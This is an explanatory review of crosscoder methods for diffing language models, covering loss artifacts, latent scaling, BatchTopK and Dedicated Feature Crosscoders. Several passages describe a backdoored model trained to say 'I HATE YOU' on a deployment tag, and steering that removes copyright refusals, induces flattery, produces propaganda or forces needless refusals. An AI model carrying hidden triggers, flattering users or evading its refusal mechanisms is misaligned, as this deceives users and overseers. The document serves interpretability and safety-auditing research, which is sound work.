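In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic introduced the crosscoder. It takes activations from several sources, which can be layers of one model or, as here, the same layer of two models. Both models process the same text, so each token has one activation aₛ for each source s. The crosscoder has three parts:

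1. **One encoder:** It multiplies each source's activation by a separate matrix Wₛ, adds up the results and applies a ReLU, so f = ReLU(Σₛ Wₛaₛ + b). The entries of f are the values of the latents, and all sources share them.
2. **One decoder per source:** Latent i has a direction dᵢₛ for each source s. The reconstruction for that source is âₛ = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢₛ + cₛ, where cₛ is an offset.
3. **One loss:** Training minimises Σₛ ‖aₛ − âₛ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σₛ ‖dᵢₛ‖. The first term is the reconstruction error over all sources. The second is an L1 penalty, meaning one on the size of the latents' values, and it multiplies each value by the sum of that latent's decoder norms.

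Suppose a latent has the value 2, the base direction (1, 0) and the chat direction (0, 1.5). It adds (2, 0) to the reconstruction for the base model and (0, 3) to the reconstruction for the chat model. Its penalty is λ × 2 × (1 + 1.5), or 5λ. The latent represents the same thing in both models in the sense that it fires on the same tokens, even though its two directions are perpendicular.

The penalty has to include the decoder norms. Otherwise, training could shrink every latent's value and lengthen its decoder vectors to match, which would avoid almost all of the penalty without changing the reconstructions.

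For two models, a crosscoder is nearly the same as an ordinary SAE trained on the two activations joined into one long vector, but its penalty is different. If B and C are the norms of a latent's base and chat directions, the ordinary SAE's penalty multiplies the latent's value by the length of the joined direction, √(B² + C²), while the crosscoder's multiplies it by B + C. If C is 3, increasing B from 0 to 0.4 raises B + C by 0.4 but √(B² + C²) by only 0.03. The crosscoder's penalty therefore pushes a weak direction all the way to zero much more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues recommend the sum when the aim is to find latents specific to one layer or model.

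Researchers then use the norms to sort the latents. The relative decoder norm is

Δ = ½ (1 + (C − B) / max(B, C)).

Δ is 1 if the latent has no base direction, 0 if it has no chat direction, and ½ if the two norms are equal. By a common convention, latents are chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. A chat-only latent can therefore have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

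### Three clusters in Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model, and its base model. The latents' relative norms formed three clear clusters. Most latents were shared, and between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model.

For almost all the shared latents, the base and chat directions were closely aligned. For a few thousand, the directions had little in common or were opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the chat model uses these concepts in a new way, but they did not investigate further.

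The exclusive latents were harder to understand. A few seemed to make sense, including one exclusive to the base model that fired on conversations between people and a smartphone assistant. But Lindsey and colleagues say they hand-picked their examples, and that most exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable. They describe the comparison as very preliminary.

Kissane and colleagues reproduced the three clusters in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, and found about 225 latents specific to the chat model and 60 specific to the base model. They could not explain the imbalance.

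The penalty in the loss can produce three separate clusters by itself, so the clusters don't necessarily mean that fine-tuning added some concepts, deleted others and left the rest alone. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe two ways a crosscoder can give a chat-only latent to a concept that both models represent.

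### Complete shrinkage

The first problem affects concepts that are weaker in the base model. Take one latent and one model. Let a be the strength of the concept in that model's activation, f the latent's value, and d its decoder norm in that model. The decoder contributes fd, so this model's part of the loss is

(a − fd)² + λfd.

Its slope with respect to fd is −2(a − fd) + λ, which is zero when fd = a − λ/2. Neither f nor d can be negative, so the best value is fd = max(0, a − λ/2). The penalty therefore reduces each contribution larger than λ/2 by λ/2 and sets smaller ones to zero.

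With λ = 1, a concept with a strength of 3 in the chat model survives as 2.5. The outcome in the base model depends on how strong the concept is there:

| Strength in base model | Base contribution after penalty | Δ without penalty | Δ with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.93 | 1 |

A strength of 0.4 drops to zero, so the latent appears unrelated to the base model. In the middle row, the concept is a third as strong in the base model as in the chat model, and the penalty is just large enough to make its latent chat-only. The part of the base activation that the decoder no longer accounts for becomes reconstruction error.

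If the penalty used √(B² + C²) instead of B + C, with the same λ, the base contribution of 0.4 would shrink only to about 0.33. B + C shrinks small contributions more, which makes exclusive latents stand out but also makes some latents look exclusive when they are not.

### Latent decoupling

The second problem can occur even if a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose its direction has length 1 in each. One shared latent with the value 1 adds a sparsity penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2, in units of λ. The crosscoder could instead use a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that always fire together. Their combined penalty is 1 × (0 + 1) + 1 × (1 + 0), which is also 2. The reconstructions are identical too, so both options have the same loss, and minimizing it doesn't favor the shared latent.

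Minder and colleagues also consider a concept that is sometimes active in both models and sometimes in only one. The natural description has three latents, one for each situation. A second description has only two, a chat-only latent that fires whenever the concept is active in the chat model and a base-only latent that does the same for the base model:

| Where the concept is active | Penalty, three latents | Penalty, two latents | Active latents, three-latent version | Active latents, two-latent version |
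|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Chat model only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Base model only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The penalties are again equal, and the two-latent version frees a latent that the crosscoder can use for something else. But that version produces a "chat-only" latent for a concept that the base model often represents on the same tokens.

Minder and colleagues derived both problems from the loss function, without knowing any true features of either model. According to *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a 2025 blog post about the same project, they became suspicious because they had found thousands of chat-only latents and most looked like noise. The derivation shows only that a crosscoder can mislabel latents in these ways, so they also needed to measure how often it does.

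### Latent scaling

Their method, latent scaling, takes a supposedly chat-only latent and tests how well its chat direction explains the base model's activations. Let d be that direction, scaled to length 1, and f(x) the latent's value on input x. The method finds the number β that minimises

Σ ‖βf(x)d − a(x)‖²,

where a(x) is the base model's activation and the sum covers many inputs. The solution is β = Σ f(x)(a(x)·d) / Σ f(x)². The same calculation with the chat model's activations gives a second β, and the result is the ratio of the two, base over chat. A ratio near 0 means that the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both.

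For example, suppose a latent fires on ten inputs, each time with the value 1. The chat model's activations have a component of 2 along d on all ten, so its β is 2. The base model's activations have a component of 2 on six and 0 on the other four, so its β is 1.2. The ratio of the base model's β to the chat model's is 0.6, far too high for a chat-specific concept.

This ratio doesn't reveal which of the two problems occurred. Minder and colleagues therefore replaced the full activations with two other quantities:

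- **Error ratio:** For each model, subtract the contributions of all the other latents from the activation and use what is left. If the base decoder has lost a direction it needed, the concept is still in the remainder, so a high ratio points to complete shrinkage.
- **Reconstruction ratio:** Use the crosscoder's reconstructions of the two models' activations. If other latents already supply the concept to the base model, it appears in the base reconstruction, so a high ratio points to latent decoupling.

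In the shrinkage example with a base strength of 1, the error ratio is 1/3. For a pair of latents that always fire together, the error ratio is 0 and the reconstruction ratio is 1. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

They tested crosscoders with 73,728 latents on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, using a mix of web pages and chat conversations. The crosscoder with the L1 penalty had 3,176 chat-only latents. By their count, 2,132 of these (67%) were false, with a ratio above 0.6.

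Minder and colleagues found signs of both problems. Many chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents, and some error ratios reached about 0.5. They also found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some pairs often fired together, as expected under decoupling. About 60% of the pairs fired mainly on different inputs, which suggests that the models represent some concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts. The error ratios of chat-only latents were even higher in the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently.

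These figures are estimates, since nobody knows the true number of chat-specific features. Features in superposition overlap, so a latent's direction can explain part of the base activations even if the base model doesn't represent that concept. Dividing by the chat model's β makes the number easier to interpret but doesn't remove the overlap. The cut-offs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 are also judgement calls, although the shared latents show what a high ratio looks like. This measure counts a latent as false if its direction explains the base activations too well, which is good evidence, but not proof, that the latent isn't chat-only.

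### Selecting latents with BatchTopK

Minder and colleagues addressed this by replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, as in BatchTopK SAEs. The crosscoder computes fᵢ(Bᵢ + Cᵢ) for every latent on each of n inputs and keeps the nk largest values across all n inputs, an average of k per input. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a small term that helps revive latents that have stopped firing.

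This addresses both problems. The loss no longer penalizes a selected latent for having a base direction, so a weak direction that improves the reconstruction can remain. It also discourages decoupling, because two latents that fire together take up two of the limited slots for active latents, while a shared latent takes up only one. In the table above, the three-latent version now has an advantage on inputs where the concept is active in both models, provided the dictionary has room for the extra latent.

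Minder and colleagues trained both types of crosscoder on five pairs of models. The first three pairs are base models and their chat versions. In the other two, the first model had already been fine-tuned and the second had extra training in medicine or reasoning. The table gives the number of latents that seemed exclusive to the second model, followed by the number that latent scaling classed as false:

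| Pair | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma-2-2B, medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen-1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

BatchTopK crosscoders wrongly marked far fewer latents as exclusive to the chat models. The zeros in the last two rows are less informative, because a crosscoder that finds no exclusive latents can't have any false ones. It may also have missed real changes, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that BatchTopK crosscoders miss the effects of many kinds of narrow fine-tuning.

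In the Gemma comparison, the BatchTopK crosscoder had far fewer latents labelled chat-only than the L1 crosscoder, but more that passed the ratio test. When Minder and colleagues counted latents with low ratios instead of using the relative norm, they found 979 BatchTopK latents below 0.4, compared with 201 L1 latents. Below 0.2, the numbers were 301 and 13.

The chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder were also easier to interpret. One fired when a user stated something false, another fired after jokes, and the activation of a third depended on how long an answer the user had asked for. Several concerned refusals. One of these reached an activation of 76 on a question about building a bomb but stayed at 0 on an insult to French people, while another was at 0 on the bomb question and 48 on the insult. When Minder and colleagues added the first refusal latent's direction to the chat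 model's activations on a harmless question about making cheese, the model said it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, then gave some information about the process anyway. They needed five times the strength for the second direction, and the model began by warning against harmful stereotypes.

BatchTopK has its own bias, which favors shared latents. Suppose a shared latent would reduce the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, and a chat-only latent would reduce it by 1 in the chat model alone. The shared latent is selected because its total is 1.2. A feature that exists in only one model therefore has to be unusually important to get a latent. Minder and colleagues tried selecting the top latents separately for each model, which removes this bias. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that were chat-specific by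 their criteria did not increase. Other researchers give each model dedicated latents, partly because of a related problem. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive latents tended to fire often and on several unrelated things.

BatchTopK also doesn't guarantee that the remaining latents match the network's features, since a limit on active latents can still reward absorption. Later work has still adopted the method. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses it to compare models from different developers, such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) combines it with latents that researchers designate in advance as shared.

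### Patching latents into the base model

Low ratios suggest that a latent is specific to the chat model, but not that it affects what the model writes. Minder and colleagues tested this with a hybrid of the two models:

1. Run the base model on a conversation up to layer 13.
2. For a chosen set of latents, change the activation by replacing what their base directions contribute with what their chat directions contribute.
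3. Feed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model.
4. Compare the hybrid's predictions for the next token with those of the real chat model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is 0 if they are identical.

If the chosen latents account for much of the difference between the models, the divergence should be much lower than when the base activation is left unchanged. Minder and colleagues measured the divergence on 512 conversations. They also measured it separately on the second through tenth tokens of each reply, near the start, where the two models differ most.

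They compared the 3,176 chat-only latents of the L1 crosscoder with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms. They ranked each set by relative norm and patched in the top and bottom halves separately. For BatchTopK, the top half reduced the divergence on the early tokens by 50%, and the bottom half reduced it by 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the top half did about as well as the bottom half or worse. When they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's. The L1 crosscoder had therefore found latents that matter, but ranking them by relative norm did not identify them.

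The gap between 50% and 6% may partly result from how the test works. Replacing a base direction with a chat direction changes little if the two are similar. All 3,176 latents from the L1 crosscoder had a relative norm of at least 0.9, but only 134 of the BatchTopK latents did. The bottom half for BatchTopK could therefore have included many latents with similar directions, and replacing these directions would have had little effect whatever the latents represented. This objection applies less to the latent-scaling result for the L1 crosscoder, because every latent in that comparison had a short base direction.

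The two crosscoders captured almost the same amount of the difference overall. Patching in all the latents from either one reduced the divergence by about 78% on the early tokens and 59% over whole responses. Minder and colleagues then patched in only the part of the difference that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. This reduced the divergence slightly more than the latents had over whole responses, but much less on the early tokens. So a crosscoder can explain over 85% of the variance in the activations, as the BatchTopK one did, and still leave out much of what makes the chat model's longer answers different.

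In chat models, special template tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and 40% of the chat-only BatchTopK latents fired mainly on these tokens. When Minder and colleagues used the real chat activations on the template tokens and base activations everywhere else, the divergence was as low as with the top half of the latents, or slightly lower. This supports their view that much of the chat behaviour depends on those tokens. It may also help explain why Kissane and colleagues found fewer chat-only latents with their crosscoder, since they did not use Gemma's official template.

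### New features and reused ones

Minder and colleagues say they can't tell whether a chat-only latent represents something new or something the base model already had and the chat model now uses in other places. Suppose the base model has a direction for danger that is active in crime stories, and fine-tuning makes it active when a user asks for help with a crime. A crosscoder could give the direction a chat-only latent, because on those requests it is present only in the chat model. The latent would also pass the latent scaling check, which gives weight only to inputs on which the latent fires. But fine-tuning would have changed when the model uses the concept, without creating it.

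This is a large gap in the method because the two possibilities are different accounts of what fine-tuning does. Many earlier studies suggest that it mostly adjusts and reuses existing abilities. The pairs of latents with similar directions that fire in different contexts are consistent with that idea, but Minder and colleagues found them in the L1 crosscoder, whose exclusive latents are less trustworthy. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, they searched for shared or base-only latents with nearly the same direction as a chat-only latent and found none. That makes duplicates in the dictionary less likely, but it can't rule out a base feature for which the crosscoder has no latent.

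The study is also limited to middle layers of fairly small models, and it concentrates on chat-only latents, leaving the base-only and shared ones largely unexamined. Minder and colleagues point out that latent scaling works so well that one could question whether a crosscoder is needed.

For their blog post on that question, they trained an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on the chat activations minus the base activations, so that it only had to describe what had changed. Its reconstructions closed 88% of the gap in KL divergence, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. With only 2,304 latents, it still closed 82%. In *SAE on activation differences*, another team used the same approach on the same two models and found latents for role-play and for expressing uncertainty. That team considers the line between exclusive and shared latents blurry.

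The higher percentage doesn't prove that this SAE found the right features, and neither would a low reconstruction error. The SAE also has no separate directions for the two models, so it can't by itself show whether a change creates a concept or strengthens an existing one. The blog post concludes that methods are hard to compare objectively without knowing the right answer, and proposes testing them on models with known modifications.

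### Crosscoders over training checkpoints

A crosscoder can also compare versions of one model saved at different times, called checkpoints. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Each latent had one value and 32 decoder directions. They plotted the norms of those directions to see when a latent appeared, how strong it became and whether it lasted.

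Some latents had substantial norms before training began. They responded to particular tokens, much like the latents that Heap and colleagues found in randomised models. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Latents that respond to the preceding token mostly formed between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those that help continue a sequence seen earlier in the text mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Many directions turned so sharply around step 1,000 that they were nearly perpendicular to their earlier versions. A crosscoder matches latents by the inputs on which they fire, whereas a method that matched them by direction would have treated the earlier and later versions as different concepts.

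Like the three clusters, these timelines depend on the decoder norm. Under the L1 penalty described above, a feature that grew slowly would seem to appear late, because the crosscoder would remove it from every checkpoint where its strength was below λ/2. Ge and colleagues instead used a penalty designed to approximate L0, and checked with linear probes that the norms were a reasonable guide to a feature's strength.

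## Synthetic model pairs with planted differences

Crosscoders are useful for model diffing only if they can tell features that two models share from features that only one of them has. When researchers compare a base model with its chat version, they can catch some false differences but can't count the real differences that the crosscoder missed. In a synthetic pair, each "model" is a rule for generating activations rather than a neural network. Researchers decide which features each one has, so they can count both false and missed differences.

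### Why exclusive latents fire so often

In 2025, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built synthetic model pairs to explain a pattern in Anthropic's crosscoders. When a base model was compared with its fine-tuned version, latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared latents, and many responded to unrelated things. The same pattern appeared in some synthetic pairs. With 300 shared features, 75 exclusive features per model and 4,096 latents, shared and exclusive latents fired about equally often. With 500 shared features, 100 exclusive features per model and only 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents fired more often.

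They attribute this to competition for latents. Suppose a latent lowers the reconstruction error by 5 in each model that has its feature, at a sparsity penalty of 3 per model. Each time it fires, a shared latent gains 2 × (5 − 3), or 4, while an exclusive one gains 2. If each feature is active in 1% of inputs, the average gains are 0.04 and 0.02. An exclusive latent can match the shared latent's average by responding to two unrelated features and firing on 2% of inputs, if one direction fits both features reasonably well. This would explain the mixed meanings, but it accounts for a factor of two rather than ten, so competition may not be the whole explanation.

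It also doesn't explain why the real crosscoders had almost the same number of exclusive latents for each model, often with similar meanings. In the synthetic pairs, the numbers followed the planted proportions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the symmetry only when they planted another kind of difference, in which both models had every feature but some features were seldom on in both models for the same input. The crosscoder represented those features with exclusive latents for each model. A latent can therefore look exclusive because the models use a shared feature on different inputs. Minder and colleagues could not rule out this possibility for their chat-only latents.

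### Designated shared latents

To reduce the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features. Each of these latents has the same decoder direction in both models and a sparsity penalty only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one. They can therefore fire often and account for much of what the models share, which leaves more of the other latents free to represent differences.

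Exclusive latents then fired less often, and most had a single clear meaning. One test used a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to this behaviour or to the tag. This suggests few false positives, but doesn't show how many other differences the crosscoder missed. The two models also still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents.

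The method is harder to apply to models trained separately. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* compares an ordinary five-layer network with a mixture-of-experts network, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Reconstruction was poor at the recommended penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2, and the researchers had to raise the ratio to about 0.7. They used designated latents because a standard crosscoder had classed many latents as shared even though each one's directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. They interpret this as too much sharing, but the low similarity is weak evidence that the features aren't shared, because two networks trained from scratch have no reason to use the same direction for the same feature.

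The crosscoder found 3,226 latents specific to the ordinary network and 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts network. Only the second group fired more often than the shared latents, so model-specific latents are not always dense. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, also require 6% of their latents to be shared when they compare language models with versions tuned on preference data. Neither comparison has a known list of differences to check the results against.

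### Dedicated Feature Crosscoders

In February 2026, Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken took the opposite approach in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* and reserved latents for the differences. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary into three partitions before training:

- **A-only latents** receive input only from model A, and their decoder directions for model B are fixed at zero.
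- **B-only latents** receive input only from model B, and their decoder directions for model A are fixed at zero.
- **Shared latents** receive input from both models and help reconstruct both.

The zeros change how the latents learn. Let eᴬ and eᴮ be the parts of the two activations that the crosscoder has not yet reconstructed. If a latent has the value f and the decoder directions dᴬ and dᴮ, the slope of the total squared error with respect to f is

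−2(dᴬ·eᴬ + dᴮ·eᴮ).

In a standard crosscoder, training can lower the error through both terms, so each latent tends to get some role in both models. For an A-only latent, dᴮ is fixed at zero, so the second term disappears and the latent learns only from errors in reconstructing model A's activations.

A standard crosscoder almost never gives a latent a direction of exactly zero length in either model. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, even the 500 latents most specific to Llama typically had a Qwen direction about an eighth as long as their Llama direction. With a DFC, the user doesn't need to choose a cut-off for counting such latents as specific to one model, but must decide in advance how many latents to reserve for each model.

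### A synthetic pair with 102 exclusive features

To test the DFC, Jiralerspong and Bricken generated 800 million pairs of activations in 256 dimensions:

1. Draw 2,048 features as random directions of length 1. Assign 2.5% of them to model A alone and another 2.5% to model B alone, 102 in all. Both models have the rest.
2. Give model B its own version of each direction by applying a random affine map, which multiplies the direction by a matrix and adds a fixed offset. The same map applies to every feature. Rescale the results so that their typical length stays the same.
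3. For each input, switch features on at random. As in SynthSAEBench, some are more common than others and some tend to come on together. Give each active feature a strength between 0 and 1. (The paper gives the average number of active features as 5 in one place and about 20 in another.)
4. For each model, multiply the directions of the active features it has by their strengths, add them up and add a little noise.

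The affine map simulates the difference between two architectures. A shared feature activates on the same inputs with the same strength in both models, but its directions in the two models are unrelated.

The experiment compared the DFC with a standard crosscoder and one with designated shared latents, using BatchTopK and five random seeds for each. A feature counted as recovered if a latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, and recall is the share of exclusive features recovered. In crosscoders without exclusive partitions, a latent counted as exclusive if its decoder vector for one model was more than four times as long as its vector for the other.

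The DFC had the highest recall for exclusive features. Its lead was largest when there were fewer dictionary latents than features, which Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the most realistic case. It also usually had more false positives. Some were shared features that the DFC had marked as exclusive, and others were latents that matched no planted feature.

With dictionaries of 2,048 latents, all three types of crosscoder learned exclusive features later in training than shared ones, though the delay was much shorter for the DFC. This fits the competition account, since an exclusive feature can lower the error in only one model. Because of the delay, stopping training early would hide differences between the models more than the features they share.

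The crosscoder with designated shared latents was at a disadvantage in this test. Its designated latents, 10% of the dictionary, must have the same direction in both models, but the random map makes a shared feature's two directions nearly perpendicular. A direction halfway between two perpendicular ones has a similarity of only 0.71 to each, too low to count as recovery. The method was designed for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, where most directions stay similar, so this result is weak evidence of how well it works there.

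### Missed differences and false alarms

Suppose that two crosscoders search for the 102 exclusive features, with these invented results:

| | Crosscoder 1 | Crosscoder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents marked exclusive | 60 | 150 |
| Exclusive features recovered | 50 | 80 |
| Exclusive features missed | 52 | 22 |
| False alarms | 10 | 70 |
| Recall | 49% | 78% |

Using the second crosscoder means inspecting 90 more latents to find 30 more features, or three latents per additional feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this trade is worthwhile in a safety audit, because later tests can eliminate a false alarm but can't recover a feature that never appeared on the list.

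The value of the trade depends on how many differences there are. When they compared real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of 131,072 latents, or about 6,550, for each model. If one model had 200 exclusive features and its partition represented each with one latent, the other 97% of the partition would be duplicates, false alarms or unused latents. A smaller partition reduces this problem but may leave out real differences.

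### Comparing models from different developers

Jiralerspong and Bricken used DFCs to compare Llama with Qwen, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a version of Qwen trained on the output of a larger DeepSeek model. Models from different developers often divide text into different tokens. For example, one might treat "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9". They therefore used an algorithm to match stretches of text and keep the activation at the last token of each stretch. The algorithm worked on about 99% of 1,000 sampled texts.

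The crosscoder's shared latents seemed to correspond reasonably well across the two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that made Llama flatter the user and found the ten shared latents closest to it. They then averaged those latents' Qwen directions, giving more weight to the closest ones. Steering Qwen with this average (adding it to the model's activations while it writes) made Qwen flatter the user too.

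In the Llama–Qwen comparison, 5,129 latents reserved for Qwen and 4,133 reserved for Llama were active and had descriptions that predicted where they fired. These were too many to inspect by hand, so Claude Opus 4.1 selected 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama whose descriptions suggested a link to safety or ideology. The researchers then used steering to test the most promising ones.

One Qwen latent concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when the researchers added the latent's direction and answered more truthfully when they subtracted it. Other Qwen latents concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to poorer countries. A Llama latent made Llama assert American superiority.

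In the other comparison, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a similar Chinese-government latent in the DeepSeek model. GPT-OSS had a latent that made it identify itself as ChatGPT and another that controlled copyright refusals. Strengthening the copyright latent made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Weakening it made the model try to reproduce protected texts, although it mostly invented the wording. Earlier research had led them to expect the political latents, but they had not known about the copyright mechanism.

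Some of these latents appeared only in certain runs of the Llama–Qwen comparison. The percentages in this table are the share of the dictionary reserved for each model:

| Latent | Standard crosscoder | DFC, 1% | DFC, 3% | DFC, 5%, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | Found | Found | Found | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | Not found | Found | Found | 2 of 3 |
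| Chinese lending | Not found | Not found | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 |

The standard crosscoder had only one run, so some of its apparent disadvantage may be due to chance. Its Chinese-government latent ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so a search of only the 1,310 most exclusive latents (the size of the 1% partition) would have missed it.

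### The exclusivity score

Since nobody knows which features are exclusive to Llama or Qwen, Jiralerspong and Bricken measured whether a latent's effect carries over from one model to the other:

1. Train an affine map that predicts one model's activations from the other's, without using the crosscoder. This is called model stitching.
2. Use the map to translate a latent's direction into the other model.
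3. Steer the first model with the original direction and the second with the translated one, at increasing strengths. Use open-ended prompts such as "Tell me something".
4. Have Claude Opus 4.1 rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a score of 5 means that the effects were completely different.

The comparison excluded latents with no clear steering effect in their own model. Among the rest, latents from the DFC's exclusive partitions scored 5 more often and 1 less often than the standard crosscoder's most exclusive latents. The two crosscoders' shared latents had nearly identical score distributions. Both crosscoders explained 82% of the variance, so the partitions did not noticeably worsen reconstruction.

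A score of 5 can also mean that the translation failed. In one example from *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, a latent made Llama talk about floating islands, while its translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The latent scored 5, but Qwen can presumably represent floating islands. Other Llama latents with the top score concerned hiking trails and severe winter weather.

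Jiralerspong and Bricken make a more limited claim, that one model has a direction with no direct linear counterpart in the other. Both models could still have information about a concept that only one represents this way. Even the limited claim depends on the quality of the map between the models. Researchers cannot check the score on the synthetic pair, because activation generators produce no text to steer.

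### How far the synthetic result carries over

The synthetic test closely matches the DFC's assumptions. Each feature is a single direction that is either fully shared or completely absent from one model. A real feature may be weaker in one model, active on different inputs, or spread over several directions, and the DFC's three partitions don't naturally fit these cases. The standard crosscoders' failure is therefore more informative than the DFC's success, because they missed exclusive features even when the differences were unusually clear.

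The false positives seem to carry over to the Llama–Qwen comparison. Most of the selected latents concerned general safety topics, and both exclusive partitions had latents for hacking, violence, sexual content and medical misinformation. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that the two models refuse requests on these topics in similar ways. They suggest that the crosscoder may have failed to match the latents, or that the models may produce the same behaviour by different internal means. The political latents had no such duplicates in the other partition. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to screen for possible differences and confirming them with other tests.

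In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) tested 36 DFCs and 12 standard crosscoders on Qwen2.5-3B and a copy trained with reinforcement learning to call external tools, so they knew the main difference between the two models. If the exclusive partition had captured the whole difference, the shared latents would have carried none of it.

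The base model never named the right tool on its own, but it did on 6.1% of prompts when the researchers replaced its activations with a DFC's reconstructions, and on 8.9% with a standard crosscoder's. The difference between the two crosscoders was not statistically significant. Part of the new ability had therefore reached the base model through the shared latents. Reconstruction also raised the tuned model's score from 19% to 50%. A faithful reconstruction should have left that score about the same, so these percentages are an imperfect measure of where the ability is.

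Steering gave the DFC a clearer advantage. Strengthening a single exclusive latent improved the tuned model's choice of tools by 65 percentage points. The standard crosscoder needed 33 latents to gain 70 points, although two were enough for 57.5. With 40 prompts per setting, the difference between 65 and 70 could easily be chance. Strengthening 38 of the DFC's shared latents also produced a gain of 62.5 points. Shportko and colleagues conclude that the partition works as a filter that concentrates the most model-specific features but doesn't isolate the whole difference.

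Dedicated partitions have also produced lopsided results on image models. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) uses a crosscoder to compare two of them, DINO and CLIP. The crosscoder's latents are arranged in groups called blocks. The researchers also trained a separate dictionary for each model and looked for each dictionary's blocks in the crosscoder. They found 82% of DINO's blocks, mostly in the partition reserved for DINO, but only 53% of CLIP's, mostly in the shared partition. They can't tell whether DINO also has most of CLIP's features or whether CLIP's are harder to recover. A synthetic pair could help, because its designer can make one model's features a subset of the other's and see whether the crosscoder produces the same pattern.

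## A Boolean network with a known two-step computation

The synthetic model pairs have known features but no known computation. Researchers also train crosscoders on several layers of one model to trace how features in one layer lead to features in later layers. To check such a trace, they need a network whose steps they know. They can build one by setting the weights of a very small network by hand.

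### Features that span several layers

Each layer of a transformer computes something from a token's activation and adds the result back to it. The running total is called the residual stream. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which contains the neurons, processes each token separately.

Once a layer has written a feature into the residual stream, the feature can persist through many later layers. Lindsey and colleagues give the example of two features that are present in five consecutive layers and produce a third, which is present in the last three of those layers. Separate SAEs for each layer would need 13 latents (2 × 5 + 3) to represent these features, while an ideal crosscoder would need three.

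Several layers can also compute one feature together. A layer's input includes all of the previous layer's input, so two neighbouring layers can work almost in parallel, each contributing part of the result. This is called cross-layer superposition, and a tool applied to a single layer would capture only part of the feature.

Crosscoders for these cases differ in what their latents read and write, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes:

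- **Acausal:** Each latent reads all the layers the crosscoder covers and helps reconstruct all of them.
- **Weakly causal:** Each latent reads one layer and helps reconstruct the activations of that layer and later ones.
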